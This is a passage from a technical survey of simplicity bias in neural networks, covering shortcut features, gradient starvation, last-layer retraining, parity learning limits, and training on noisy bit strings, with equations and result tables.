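The cause is also uncertain. Switching between SGD and Adam made little difference, so the problem is not specific to either optimiser. Deleting misleading components may help simply because it leaves fewer accidental patterns for a network to fit, in which case much of the gap is estimation error. Results from large pretrained models give this explanation some support. On the ground images, deletion improved accuracy by at most 1.5% for DINOv2, which has 86 million parameters, and not at all for its 840-million-parameter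 successor, DINOv3. But those models differ in size as well as training data. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, still relied heavily on the slow components, and its accuracy fell sharply without them.

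## Choosing between two features that both predict the label

Researchers can build a dataset with two kinds of feature and choose how well each one predicts the label. They can then work out the best possible accuracy, which they can't do with the texture images, and check which feature a trained network uses.

### Two fully predictive features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues designed several such datasets for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In the basic version, each example is a list of 50 numbers. One is a linear feature, which lies between 0.1 and 1 in positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 in negative ones, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are slab features, whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes. A classifier needs several cuts to use a slab feature, but it can also reach 100% accuracy with it. The researchers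 randomly rotate the data before training, which spreads the linear feature across all 50 inputs.

A version with images joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit zero with automobiles, and the other pairs the digit one with trucks. The digit is the simple feature, but the photograph alone is nearly enough to predict the class. GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, reached 95.4% accuracy using only the photographs.

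To find out which feature a network uses, Shah and colleagues randomise one feature at a time. They give each test example the feature value of another randomly chosen example and leave everything else unchanged. If accuracy drops to 50%, the network depends entirely on that feature. If the predictions and the network's confidence in them stay the same, the network does not use the feature.

Randomising the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising all the slab features together had no effect, even on confidence. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. One network with 2,000 hidden units relied only on its single linear feature, even though it also received 249 slab features. On the joined images, four well-known image classifiers used the digit and not the photograph. Zhang and colleagues repeated the image test in 2026 and got accuracies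 of about 48% with the digit randomised and 99.85% with the photograph randomised. Adding a penalty on their own measure of complexity made no difference, which is unsurprising because the digit is already the simpler feature.

When trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. So neither the architecture nor the amount of data had prevented them from learning the slab features.

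A network that ignores the slabs loses no accuracy on the training distribution, because the linear feature always predicts the label correctly there. But it has a smaller margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary, than it could have. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote of all 50 features, and a change of size $c$ in any one feature flips that feature's vote. To overturn a unanimous decision, an attacker has to change about 25 features, and the combined change has length $\sqrt{25}\,c = 5c$. If the network uses only the linear feature, the attacker has to change only that one, and for some examples a shift of just over 0.1 is enough.

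Shah and colleagues confirmed this weakness by searching for a single small change that fools a network on many inputs. For networks trained on the basic dataset, 99.6% of the change fell on the linear feature. The same change fooled networks with other architectures, because they had all learned the same rule. The shortfall is therefore zero on the training distribution but can be very large on a distribution where the simple feature is unreliable or someone tampers with it.

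### Why the simple feature crowds out the complex one

Shah and colleagues proved that the effect occurs in a network with one hidden layer, on a simplified dataset with one linear feature, one three-band slab feature and many pure-noise inputs. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, although its weights on the slab feature have barely moved from their random starting values.

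Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the proof to a much wider family of datasets. Within each class, the features vary independently of one another. One feature, $x_1$, is at least $\gamma$ in positive examples and at most $-\gamma$ in negative ones, where $\gamma$ is 1 or more. Any number of other features may also predict the label, but none of them can do it with a single cut. The network has an infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units, and it minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, in infinitely small steps. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network is proportional to

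$$\max(0,\, 1 + \gamma x_1) - \max(0,\, 1 - \gamma x_1)$$

None of the other features appears in this formula, however many there are.

The proof describes the end of training, so unfinished training cannot be the explanation. At that point the network maximises a different kind of margin, which is its smallest output in favour of the correct label across the training examples, given weights of a fixed total size. Drawing a boundary with several cuts takes units that partly cancel one another, so the same amount of weight produces a larger margin of this kind when all of it is used on the linear feature. A classifier that used more of the features could leave the examples farther from the boundary, but training does not maximise that distance.

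Morwani and colleagues also found this behaviour on real photographs. Their trained networks depended on a few directions in the input, although the remaining directions held enough information to train a second accurate network.

Gradient starvation occurs when one feature crowds out another during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for cases where a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) generalized it into a theory of strong and weak features.

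The mechanism is visible even in a model with two weights, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yf(x)})$. One step of gradient descent on $n$ examples changes the second weight by

$$\Delta w_2 = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i\, x_{i2}}{1 + e^{\,y_i f(x_i)}}$$

where $x_{i2}$ is the value of $x_2$ in example $i$. When the model is undecided about an example, $f(x_i)$ is 0 and the denominator is 2. When the model is right and confident, with $y_i f(x_i) = 5$, the denominator is about 149, so the example pushes on $w_2$ about 75 times less. If $x_1$ is easy to learn and soon makes the model confident about every example, hardly any push is left for $w_2$, even though $x_2$ predicts the label just as well.

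Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by its effect at the end of training. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening feature $i$ lowers the final response to feature $j$. They proved that this happens in a wide network with a fixed neural tangent kernel, trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights, when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples they affect. This differs from the sum of sine waves, where each pattern of error shrank independently and a slow pattern only needed more time.

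Their main example uses points arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that follows the crescents when no straight line can separate them. But if a small shift opens a gap just wide enough for a straight line, the network separates them along the horizontal axis alone, with a boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight penalties, a switch to Adam and changes of architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

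A different penalty, called spectral decoupling, did work. It replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. This discourages extreme confidence, so each example keeps contributing to the gradient for the weaker feature. Because this remedy changes the objective, its success suggests that the original loss did not favour the boundary with the wider margin. That boundary is not always better, because starvation can protect the network from overfitting to weaker features when the dominant feature is just as reliable on new data.

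The randomness of SGD also affects how much a network relies on each feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that smaller batches made networks rely less on a shortcut. Their theory predicts that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while small batches favour the more reliable feature. The theory assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature.

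### When the preferred feature is less predictive

In a harder test, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature. In 10% of the examples, its value was a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, unrelated to the label. A classifier using only this feature gets half of those examples right by luck, so its accuracy is 95%. A classifier using the slab features, which now had seven bands, could still reach 100%.

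With the best settings from a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty, networks with one or two hidden layers scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Their accuracy again fell to 50% when the linear feature was randomised. The same networks scored 100% when trained without the linear feature. Adding that feature back as an extra input with all its weights set to zero turns such a network into a perfect classifier for the full dataset. This works despite the random rotation, because the first layer can undo it. This explicit setting of the weights therefore beats the networks trained on the full dataset by 5 to 6 percentage points on the training distribution itself.

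The networks fitted at least 98.4% of their training examples, more than the linear feature allows, so they must have memorised many of the noisy ones. Gradient descent learned the linear rule plus a set of memorised exceptions, and the exceptions don't help on new data.

In these datasets, the features differ in the shape of the boundary they need. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) compares features more generally, using two properties. Predictivity is the probability $\rho$ that the sign of a feature matches the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. The paper calls the more predictive but less available feature the core feature, and the other the shortcut.

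To make an example, they first pick a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. They then draw a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$ from a bell-shaped distribution:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

Within each class, the two values have a correlation of 0.6. The means set the predictivity: $\mu_c = 1.2816$ makes the core feature right 90% of the time, and $\mu_s = 1.0364$ makes the shortcut right 85% of the time. The network never sees these values directly. It receives 100 numbers,

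$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ sets the relative availability. At a ratio of 64, a given change in the shortcut value moves the input 64 times as far as the same change in the core value. This destroys no information, because a network can cancel the scaling with larger weights.

The best possible classifier has a simple form. Since the two classes have the same spread, it takes a weighted sum of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and checks its sign. The weights are proportional to $\mu_s - 0.6\mu_c = 0.267$ for the shortcut and $\mu_c - 0.6\mu_s = 0.660$ for the core feature. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is

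$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mu_c^2 + \mu_s^2 - 1.2\,\mu_c\mu_s}{1 - 0.6^2}}\right) = \Phi(1.324) \approx 90.7\%$$

A ReLU network can compute a weighted sum, so the best predictor the architecture allows is also the Bayes-optimal one. But at an availability ratio of 64, that predictor has to weight the core direction about 158 times as heavily as the shortcut direction.

Hermann and colleagues compare trained networks with this optimal classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$. They check how closely the network's answers $\hat y$ follow the sign of each feature. With answers of $+1$ and $-1$, the measure is

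$$\text{reliance} = \left|\,\overline{\hat{y} \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z_s)}\,\right| - \left|\,\overline{\hat{y} \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z_c)}\,\right|$$

where the bars are averages over the grid. A network that uses only the shortcut scores $+1$, and one that uses only the core feature scores $-1$. Because the optimal classifier also makes some use of the shortcut, they subtract its reliance from the network's and call the difference the shortcut bias.

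Networks with eight layers of 128 ReLU units, trained on 3,200 examples, relied more on the more available feature when both features were right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. With a predictivity of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature, and an availability ratio of 64, the bias grew with depth. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce the bias, while networks with linear units showed relatively little. These experiments used squared-error loss, so the bias does not depend on the cross-entropy loss in the gradient starvation theorem.

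Hermann and colleagues also used the neural tangent kernel to derive a rule for wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their availability, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$. With the predictivities above, a ReLU network should be more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplitude is more than 1.24 times the core feature's. The derivation approximates the kernel and assumes tightly clustered classes, and the difference in sensitivity only appears in the ninth derivative, so the rule predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

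### What the bias costs in accuracy

Reliance is not the same as lost accuracy. The same setup makes it possible to calculate how different ways of using the features would perform, both on the training distribution and on one where the shortcut has its sign reversed and so usually points to the wrong class. These figures follow from the formulas and are not measurements of trained networks:

| Classifier | Reliance | Accuracy on the training distribution | Accuracy with the shortcut reversed |
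|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | −1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Optimal for the training distribution | −0.67 | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Equal reliance on both | 0 | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Shortcut only | +1 | 85.0% | 15.0% |

Even the most extreme preference for the shortcut lowers accuracy on the training distribution by at most 5.7 points. A classifier that relies equally on both features loses less than one point, even though its shortcut bias is 0.67. If each feature were right 90% of the time, the optimal classifier would score 92.4% and either feature alone would score 90%, so the bias could lower accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

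When the shortcut is reversed, the classifier that relies equally on both features does no better than chance. The classifier that is optimal for the training distribution also loses more than five points then, so part of the loss comes from the training data and would occur even if gradient descent were unbiased.

Similar effects appear in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the shortcut and core values. When both shapes predicted the label equally well, the network's bias toward the circle increased with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the bias persisted even if the circle was less predictive.

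They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all improved accuracy on these birds.

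Outside synthetic data, availability and predictivity are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises as the shortcut becomes more strongly correlated with the true label. If availability were defined as whatever the network ends up using, it could not explain why the network uses one feature over another. Hermann and colleagues avoid that problem by setting the amplitude or object size before training.

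Availability also depends on the architecture. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on features built from the parity of bit strings, where longer strings make a feature less available. The transformers handled noisy features better but had more trouble learning complex ones, even when those were highly predictive and data was plentiful. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings, so architecture alone may not explain the difference.

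### Recovering the neglected feature

A network may compute a feature in its hidden layers even if its predictions don't use it. In that case, only the last layer, which turns the hidden layers' output into a prediction, needs to change. Deep feature reweighting, the original form of last-layer retraining, keeps the trained hidden layers fixed and fits a new last layer on held-out examples in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. For Waterbirds, that means as many water birds on land as on water.

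Later work reported gains even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. On two image datasets and two text datasets, they measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the network handles worst. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the total amount of data fixed.

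Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out examples were better balanced than the training set. The retrained network's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained from the start on data with the same balance as the held-out set. The correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on a dataset of online comments. Hill and colleagues argue that methods that appear to work without group labels also improve the balance indirectly. One such method gives extra weight to examples the original network got wrong, which has much the same effect as adding minority examples.

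Much of the poor performance on minority groups therefore comes from the make-up of the training data, so raising worst-group accuracy is not enough to show that a network fell short on the training distribution. But imbalance does not explain all of the poor performance, because Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified.

The retraining results also provide little evidence about whether training on biased data teaches a network the neglected feature. All the networks in the study by Hill and colleagues had already trained on a large general collection of images or text, and may have learned the feature there.

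Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, tested recovery on a variant of the joined images with four classes. One digit always accompanied automobiles and cats, and another always accompanied trucks and dogs, but the label depended only on the photograph. The digit therefore narrowed the label to two classes, and the network needed the photograph to tell them apart. When Du paired digits and photographs freely at test time, accuracy was 49.24%. Retraining the last layer raised it to 68.12%, about halfway to the 87.75% reached by a network trained on the photographs alone.

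The errors suggest why it did not recover more. When a dog appeared with the digit that had accompanied cats, the network classified it as a cat 99% of the time, but it told vehicles from animals correctly in 96.83% of all test images. The network had learned to separate vehicles from animals, which the digit could not do. It had learned much less about the differences between cats and dogs or between automobiles and trucks, because the digit was enough to tell them apart, and a new last layer cannot use information that the hidden layers do not carry.

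Stopping training earlier may preserve more of that information. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* proves that, on a dataset that is not linearly separable, a network's dependence on a few directions can become stronger late in training. Features from the middle of training might therefore adapt better to new tasks, and experiments on images that join a digit with a photograph support this.

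Another approach is to train several networks so that they use different features. Shah and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles don't do this. Each network learned the same simple feature, so their combined prediction still didn't depend on the complex ones. Morwani and colleagues trained networks one after another, each time removing the input directions that earlier networks had used. The resulting ensembles of real-image classifiers were much more robust to random noise.

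In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) also trained networks in successive rounds, using a constrained form of gradient descent that pushes each round toward features the earlier ones missed. The middle layers of networks from later rounds held substantially more information about the CIFAR photographs. But in tests of how well the learned features transferred to new image distributions, ensembles built this way did no better than ensembles of independently trained networks.

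## Boolean functions: parity, and learning from inputs with flipped bits

Unlike the two-feature datasets, a parity task has no easier feature for gradient descent to learn instead. The label is whether a few hidden bits contain an odd number of ones, and a network that has found most of those bits predicts no better than one that has found none.

In the sparse version, the input is a string of $n$ random bits, and the label is the parity of $k$ of them. The learner has to work out which $k$. With three relevant bits, the labels are:

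| First two relevant bits | Label if the third is 0 | Label if the third is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

Every row contains one 0 and one 1, so knowing two of the three bits is no help at all. The same holds for any $k$. If bits and labels are written as $+1$ and $-1$, the parity of a subset $S$ is the product $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$, and the parities of two different subsets are uncorrelated:

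$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)] = 0 \quad \text{when } S \neq S'$$

A guess with two right bits and one wrong one therefore scores 50%, the same as a guess with three wrong ones.

A single cosine unit can represent the function, with a weight of $\pi$ on each relevant bit and zero on the rest, because $\cos(\pi m)$ is $+1$ when the number of ones among those bits, $m$, is even and $-1$ when it is odd. With ReLU units, one hidden layer of $k$ units is enough, according to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). The best-in-class accuracy is 100%, so a network stuck at chance falls 50 percentage points short.

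### The limit on learning from averages

The standard explanation of why training struggles uses the statistical-query model. In this model, the learner chooses a function $q$ of the input and label, with values between $-1$ and $1$, and receives only the average of $q$ over the data, with an error of up to $\tau$. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent is similar because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples, which a batch only estimates.

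Because the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of a query's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. At most $1/\tau^2$ subsets can therefore shift the average by more than $\tau$. For all other subsets the learner may receive the same reply, so one query rules out only about $1/\tau^2$ candidates. A learner that makes $T$ queries needs

$$\frac{T}{\tau^2} \geq \Omega(n^k)$$

where $\Omega(n^k)$ means at least a constant times $n^k$. With 100 bits, 10 of them relevant, there are about 17 trillion possible subsets. If $\tau$ is 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of them, and the learner needs around 1.7 billion queries.

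A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Each example is a linear equation in which it only matters whether the sum is odd or even. With somewhat more than 100 examples, one for each unknown bit and a few extra, Gaussian elimination (the school method for solving simultaneous equations) can therefore find the subset in polynomial time. The lower bound applies to learners that work from approximate averages, and parity without noise is not hard for computers in general.

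Elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because it keeps adding equations together and the errors accumulate. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that every algorithm then needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, even with very little noise. Barak and colleagues trace this conjecture to a 2003 paper by Michael Alekhnovich and note that several cryptographic schemes depend on it. When any number of bits may be relevant, an algorithm from 2003 takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time, as Kothari and Lin (2026) note in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*. That is faster than trying every subset but still far from polynomial.

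Recent work still treats the hardness of noisy parity as an assumption. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds the hidden subset with constant probability. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Li, 2026) gives such assumptions some support. It shows that an algorithm that solved a small fraction of cases could be turned into one that solves almost all cases of a related problem. But hardness conjectures can be disproved, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis was in October 2026, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026).

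Another gap in the proved bound is that it covers gradient descent only when the gradients are imprecise. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that SGD with small enough batches can learn anything that is efficiently learnable from examples, provided the network is specially designed to simulate other algorithms. Those designs look nothing like the networks people normally train.

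### Progress before the sudden drop

Ordinary networks learn small parities and come close to the statistical-query limit. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations with SGD, using new random examples at every step. The inputs had up to 30 bits ($n$), of which up to four ($k$) were relevant. For every combination of problem size, batch size, loss and type of starting weights, at least five of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates. Transformers also succeeded, but needed larger batches and the Adam optimiser. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(k)}$ on these small problems and faster on larger ones.

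In most of these runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. None of a million runs finished far ahead of the typical time, whereas a random search, which could also produce a sudden drop, would sometimes succeed early. The finishing time also depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw.

The simplest case shows what happens during the plateau. Take one ReLU unit with every weight set to 1, and a loss that rewards outputs correlated with the label. The average push on weight $i$ is then

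$$\mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S(x)\; x_i\; \mathbf{1}\Big[\textstyle\sum_j x_j \geq 0\Big]\right]$$

If bit $i$ is relevant, $x_i$ cancels its own copy in the product and leaves $k-1$ bits; otherwise the product grows to $k+1$ bits. The last factor is a majority vote of all the bits, which correlates more strongly with the shorter product when $k$ is even and much smaller than $n$. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap. With 51 bits, four of them relevant, their formulas give a push of about 0.00115 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each irrelevant one.

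Both numbers are so small that, even in an average over 400,000 examples, the random error is about as large as the bigger one. But the pushes on the relevant weights add up over many steps, while accuracy stays near chance until those weights stand out. Barak and colleagues proved that two-layer networks learn parity this way if the batches are very large. They also proved that a simplified architecture spends almost all of its training time with an error above 49%. A network stopped on this plateau therefore has nearly the full 50-point shortfall, even if it was about to succeed.

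### Staircases

Adding easier terms to a hard parity can make it learnable. Abbe and colleagues studied the function

$$S_k(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_k$$

which contains the full parity of $k$ bits as its last term. They trained a five-layer ReLU network on inputs of 30 bits, with $k = 10$. The network learned the whole sum almost perfectly. When they trained the same network with the same settings on the last term alone, it learned nothing. Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, since ten ReLU units can compute that parity and each layer had 40.

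The first term is a single bit that correlates with the output by itself, so the network learns it quickly. To learn the second term, it only has to find the bit that multiplies the first, and each later term adds one more bit in the same way. Each of the ten steps has at most 30 candidates, whereas the lone parity has to be found among about 30 million subsets. Abbe and colleagues tracked the terms during training and found that the network learned them from shortest to longest.

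A function has the staircase property if, for every term with two or more bits, it has another term with all but one of those bits, and if the sizes of its coefficients lie within fixed bounds. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network with quadratic units, trained one layer and one unit at a time, can learn any such function in polynomial time if the function has few enough terms. For standard networks trained with ordinary SGD, the evidence is experimental.

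They also conjecture that gradient descent on ordinary networks fails on some functions that other statistical-query learners can handle. Suppose the staircase starts at a product of $j$ bits and continues to the product of all $n$. An algorithm that knows this can start from the full product and remove one bit at a time, which takes at most $n$ checks per step. A network trained from scratch has no short first term to start from. If the conjecture is right, part of the shortfall on such functions comes from how networks search rather than from the statistical-query limit.

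### Training on flipped bits, testing on clean ones

So far the training and test inputs have come from the same source. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the training inputs contain errors. They take a clean random string $X$, compute its label $f(X)$, and then flip each bit of the string independently with probability $p$ to get a noisy string $Z$. They train a network to predict the original label from $Z$, and ask whether it learns $f$ and so labels clean strings correctly.

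The best predictor for noisy strings may be a different function. It guesses whichever label is more likely given the string it receives:

$$f_N^*(z) = \operatorname{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Z = z]\big)$$

with labels written as $+1$ and $-1$. Take the AND function of two bits, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. If the noisy string is 11, the original was also 11 with probability $(1-p)^2$. The other strings work out similarly:

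| Noisy string | Chance that the label is 1, $p = 0.2$ | Chance that the label is 1, $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 4% | 9% |
| 01 or 10 | 16% | 21% |
| 11 | 64% | 49% |

When $p$ is 0.2, the best predictor is AND itself. When $p$ is 0.3, even the string 11 is labeled 0 more often than 1, so the best predictor always answers 0. This is right for 75% of noisy strings, while AND is right for 74.5%. On clean strings, AND is always right, but the constant answer is right only 75% of the time.

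For parity, the best noisy predictor is always the parity function. A noisy string has the same parity as the original with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-2p)^k}{2}$$

which is above one half for any $p$ below 0.5. This makes bit flips equivalent to wrong labels, so the task is an instance of noisy parity. With four relevant bits and $p = 0.2$, a network that has learned the parity perfectly still gets only 56.5% of noisy strings right. The majority function of an odd number of bits is also its own best noisy predictor.

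Peters and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, which read their input one symbol at a time. They tested both on computing the majority of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50, and the parity of four bits among 20. After removing settings that consistently failed on clean data, they trained 300 networks of each type for each task and noise rate, with random starting weights and settings. On majority, the median transformer came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs, and at modest noise rates it beat the best of the 300 LSTMs. Parity was harder for both, and most runs either learned it or failed completely. Transformers sometimes learned it from noisy strings, but LSTMs almost never did.

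Peters and colleagues link the transformers' success to their bias toward low sensitivity, that is, toward functions whose output changes for few single-bit flips. Earlier work had found this bias to be stronger in transformers than in LSTMs. It clearly helps when the training data are clean and the test data are noisy. If a network has an error rate of $\epsilon$ on clean strings and an average sensitivity of $I$, its error rate on noisy ones is at most

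$$\epsilon + pI$$

With $I = 1$ and 5% of bits flipped, noise adds at most five percentage points to the error. The same bias can be a disadvantage when the noise is in the training data instead.

### Near-optimal on the wrong distribution

Parity and odd majority are unusual. For a typical function, enough noise makes the best noisy predictor differ from the function that produced the labels, and it is usually less sensitive. Peters and colleagues proved that, for random functions of many bits, its average sensitivity is about

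$$\frac{n}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}\right)$$

A random function of 100 bits has an average sensitivity of 50. By this formula, the best noisy predictor has a sensitivity of 34 when $p$ is 0.2 and 24 when $p$ is 0.3. There are exceptions, but Peters and colleagues found none among several million random functions of five to eight bits.

They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on only a few of ten bits. The transformers generally failed to learn the original function unless the best predictor for noisy strings was nearly identical to it, but their accuracy on new noisy strings was close to the best possible, with little overfitting. They fell short only on clean strings, which they never saw in training.

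This result doesn't show that simplicity bias caused the failure. Any learner that did well enough on the noisy data would have ended up with the same wrong function, whether or not it preferred simple functions. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that as the noisy predictor becomes simpler than the original function, it usually also becomes more accurate on noisy strings.

To separate the two explanations, they looked for a function whose best noisy predictor is simpler but hardly more accurate. They chose one that is 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1, with $p = 0.2$. Applying the definition above shows that the best noisy predictor answers 1 when two, three or four bits are 1. The calculation gives the following, with two other functions for comparison:

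| Function and noise rate | Predictor | Accuracy on noisy strings | Accuracy on clean strings | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four of eight, $p = 0.2$ | original function | 62.0% | 100% | 3.5 |
| | best for noisy strings | 62.4% | 89.1% | 2.6 |
| At least two of four, $p = 0.32$ | original function | 68.0% | 100% | 1.5 |
| | best for noisy strings | 70.2% | 75.0% | 0.5 |
| Both of two (AND), $p = 0.3$ | original function | 74.5% | 100% | 1.0 |
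| | best for noisy strings | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 |

In the first case, the two predictors differ only on strings with exactly two ones. About 1,100 of the 10,000 training examples are such strings, and in expectation 51.8% of them have the label 1. The excess over 50% is about the size of the chance variation in a sample that large. The training data therefore provide little evidence for one function over the other, and the network's own bias can determine which one it learns.

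Transformers failed to learn the original function because they moved toward the simpler predictor, while LSTMs failed because they memorised the training examples.

Peters and colleagues then added a term to the transformer's loss, approximately

$$-\lambda\, I[\hat f]$$

where $I[\hat f]$ is the average sensitivity of the function $\hat f$ that the network currently computes. Because of the minus sign, a more sensitive function has a lower loss, so the term pushes the network toward complexity. (In the abstract they describe it as a penalty on high sensitivity, but that would push the network further into the trap.) With $\lambda$ near 1, transformers learned the original function. The architecture can therefore represent it, and a changed objective is enough to make training find it.

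The remedy worked only for a narrow range of $\lambda$. On the majority of four bits, the second case in the table, it failed for all of the many values of $\lambda$ tested. There the simpler, wrong function has a larger advantage, being 2.2 points more accurate on noisy strings instead of 0.4. Someone who wanted the original function would also have to know in advance that the wrong one fits the noisy data better. Peters and colleagues suspect that language models learning arithmetic from text with errors could have a similar problem, but they tested only bit strings.

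### Too many different examples

Paren's comparison of transformers and fully connected networks used noise that cannot cause this problem. In a fixed share of examples, the noise flips one relevant bit, which for parity has the same effect as flipping the label. If fewer than half of the examples are affected, the true parity is the best predictor for both noisy and clean strings.

The results on noise agree with those of Peters and colleagues. Transformers tended to learn the parity, while the fully connected networks often memorised the noisy examples, much as the LSTMs had. But the transformers also failed on some parities that had no noise at all. Half of the bits were relevant in these tasks, and the transformers did worse when they had more distinct examples to learn from. The following accuracies are for transformers on strings of 18 bits:

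| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, steps scaled with data | Test accuracy, steps scaled with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the network memorised its training set, so the shortfall was mostly estimation error. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit the training set in 10,000 steps. Training for 100,000 steps on the same amount of data brought it to 100% accuracy, so the 50-point shortfall came from unfinished training. These failures occur on the training distribution, unlike those in the flipped-bit experiments.

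More steps did not entirely remove the slowdown. On 22-bit strings, transformers trained on 240,000 examples reached a training accuracy of only 77.1%, while those trained on 24,000 examples for a tenth as many steps reached 90.4%. The fully connected networks did not slow down in this way. With 10,000 steps, they reliably learned parities on strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000 examples.

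Paren suggests that more varied data may make the useful part of each gradient harder to distinguish from noise, but did not measure this. Starting with less data helped. The best of three schedules for 80,000 examples used a tenth of them for the first 90% of training, then switched to the full set. All of these transformers used AdamW, so the experiments do not show whether SGD would slow down in the same way.

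## Multiplying two numbers: a solution the network can hold but does not find

Some of the transformers that stalled on noise-free parity learned it with longer training. In a similar experiment on multiplication, neither longer training nor a larger network helped, even though a small network can represent the solution.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. The network receives the digits of both numbers and has to write the eight digits of the product one at a time, starting with the units, without writing out any working first. Every problem has only one right answer, so the Bayes-optimal predictor is always right.

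### One architecture, two results

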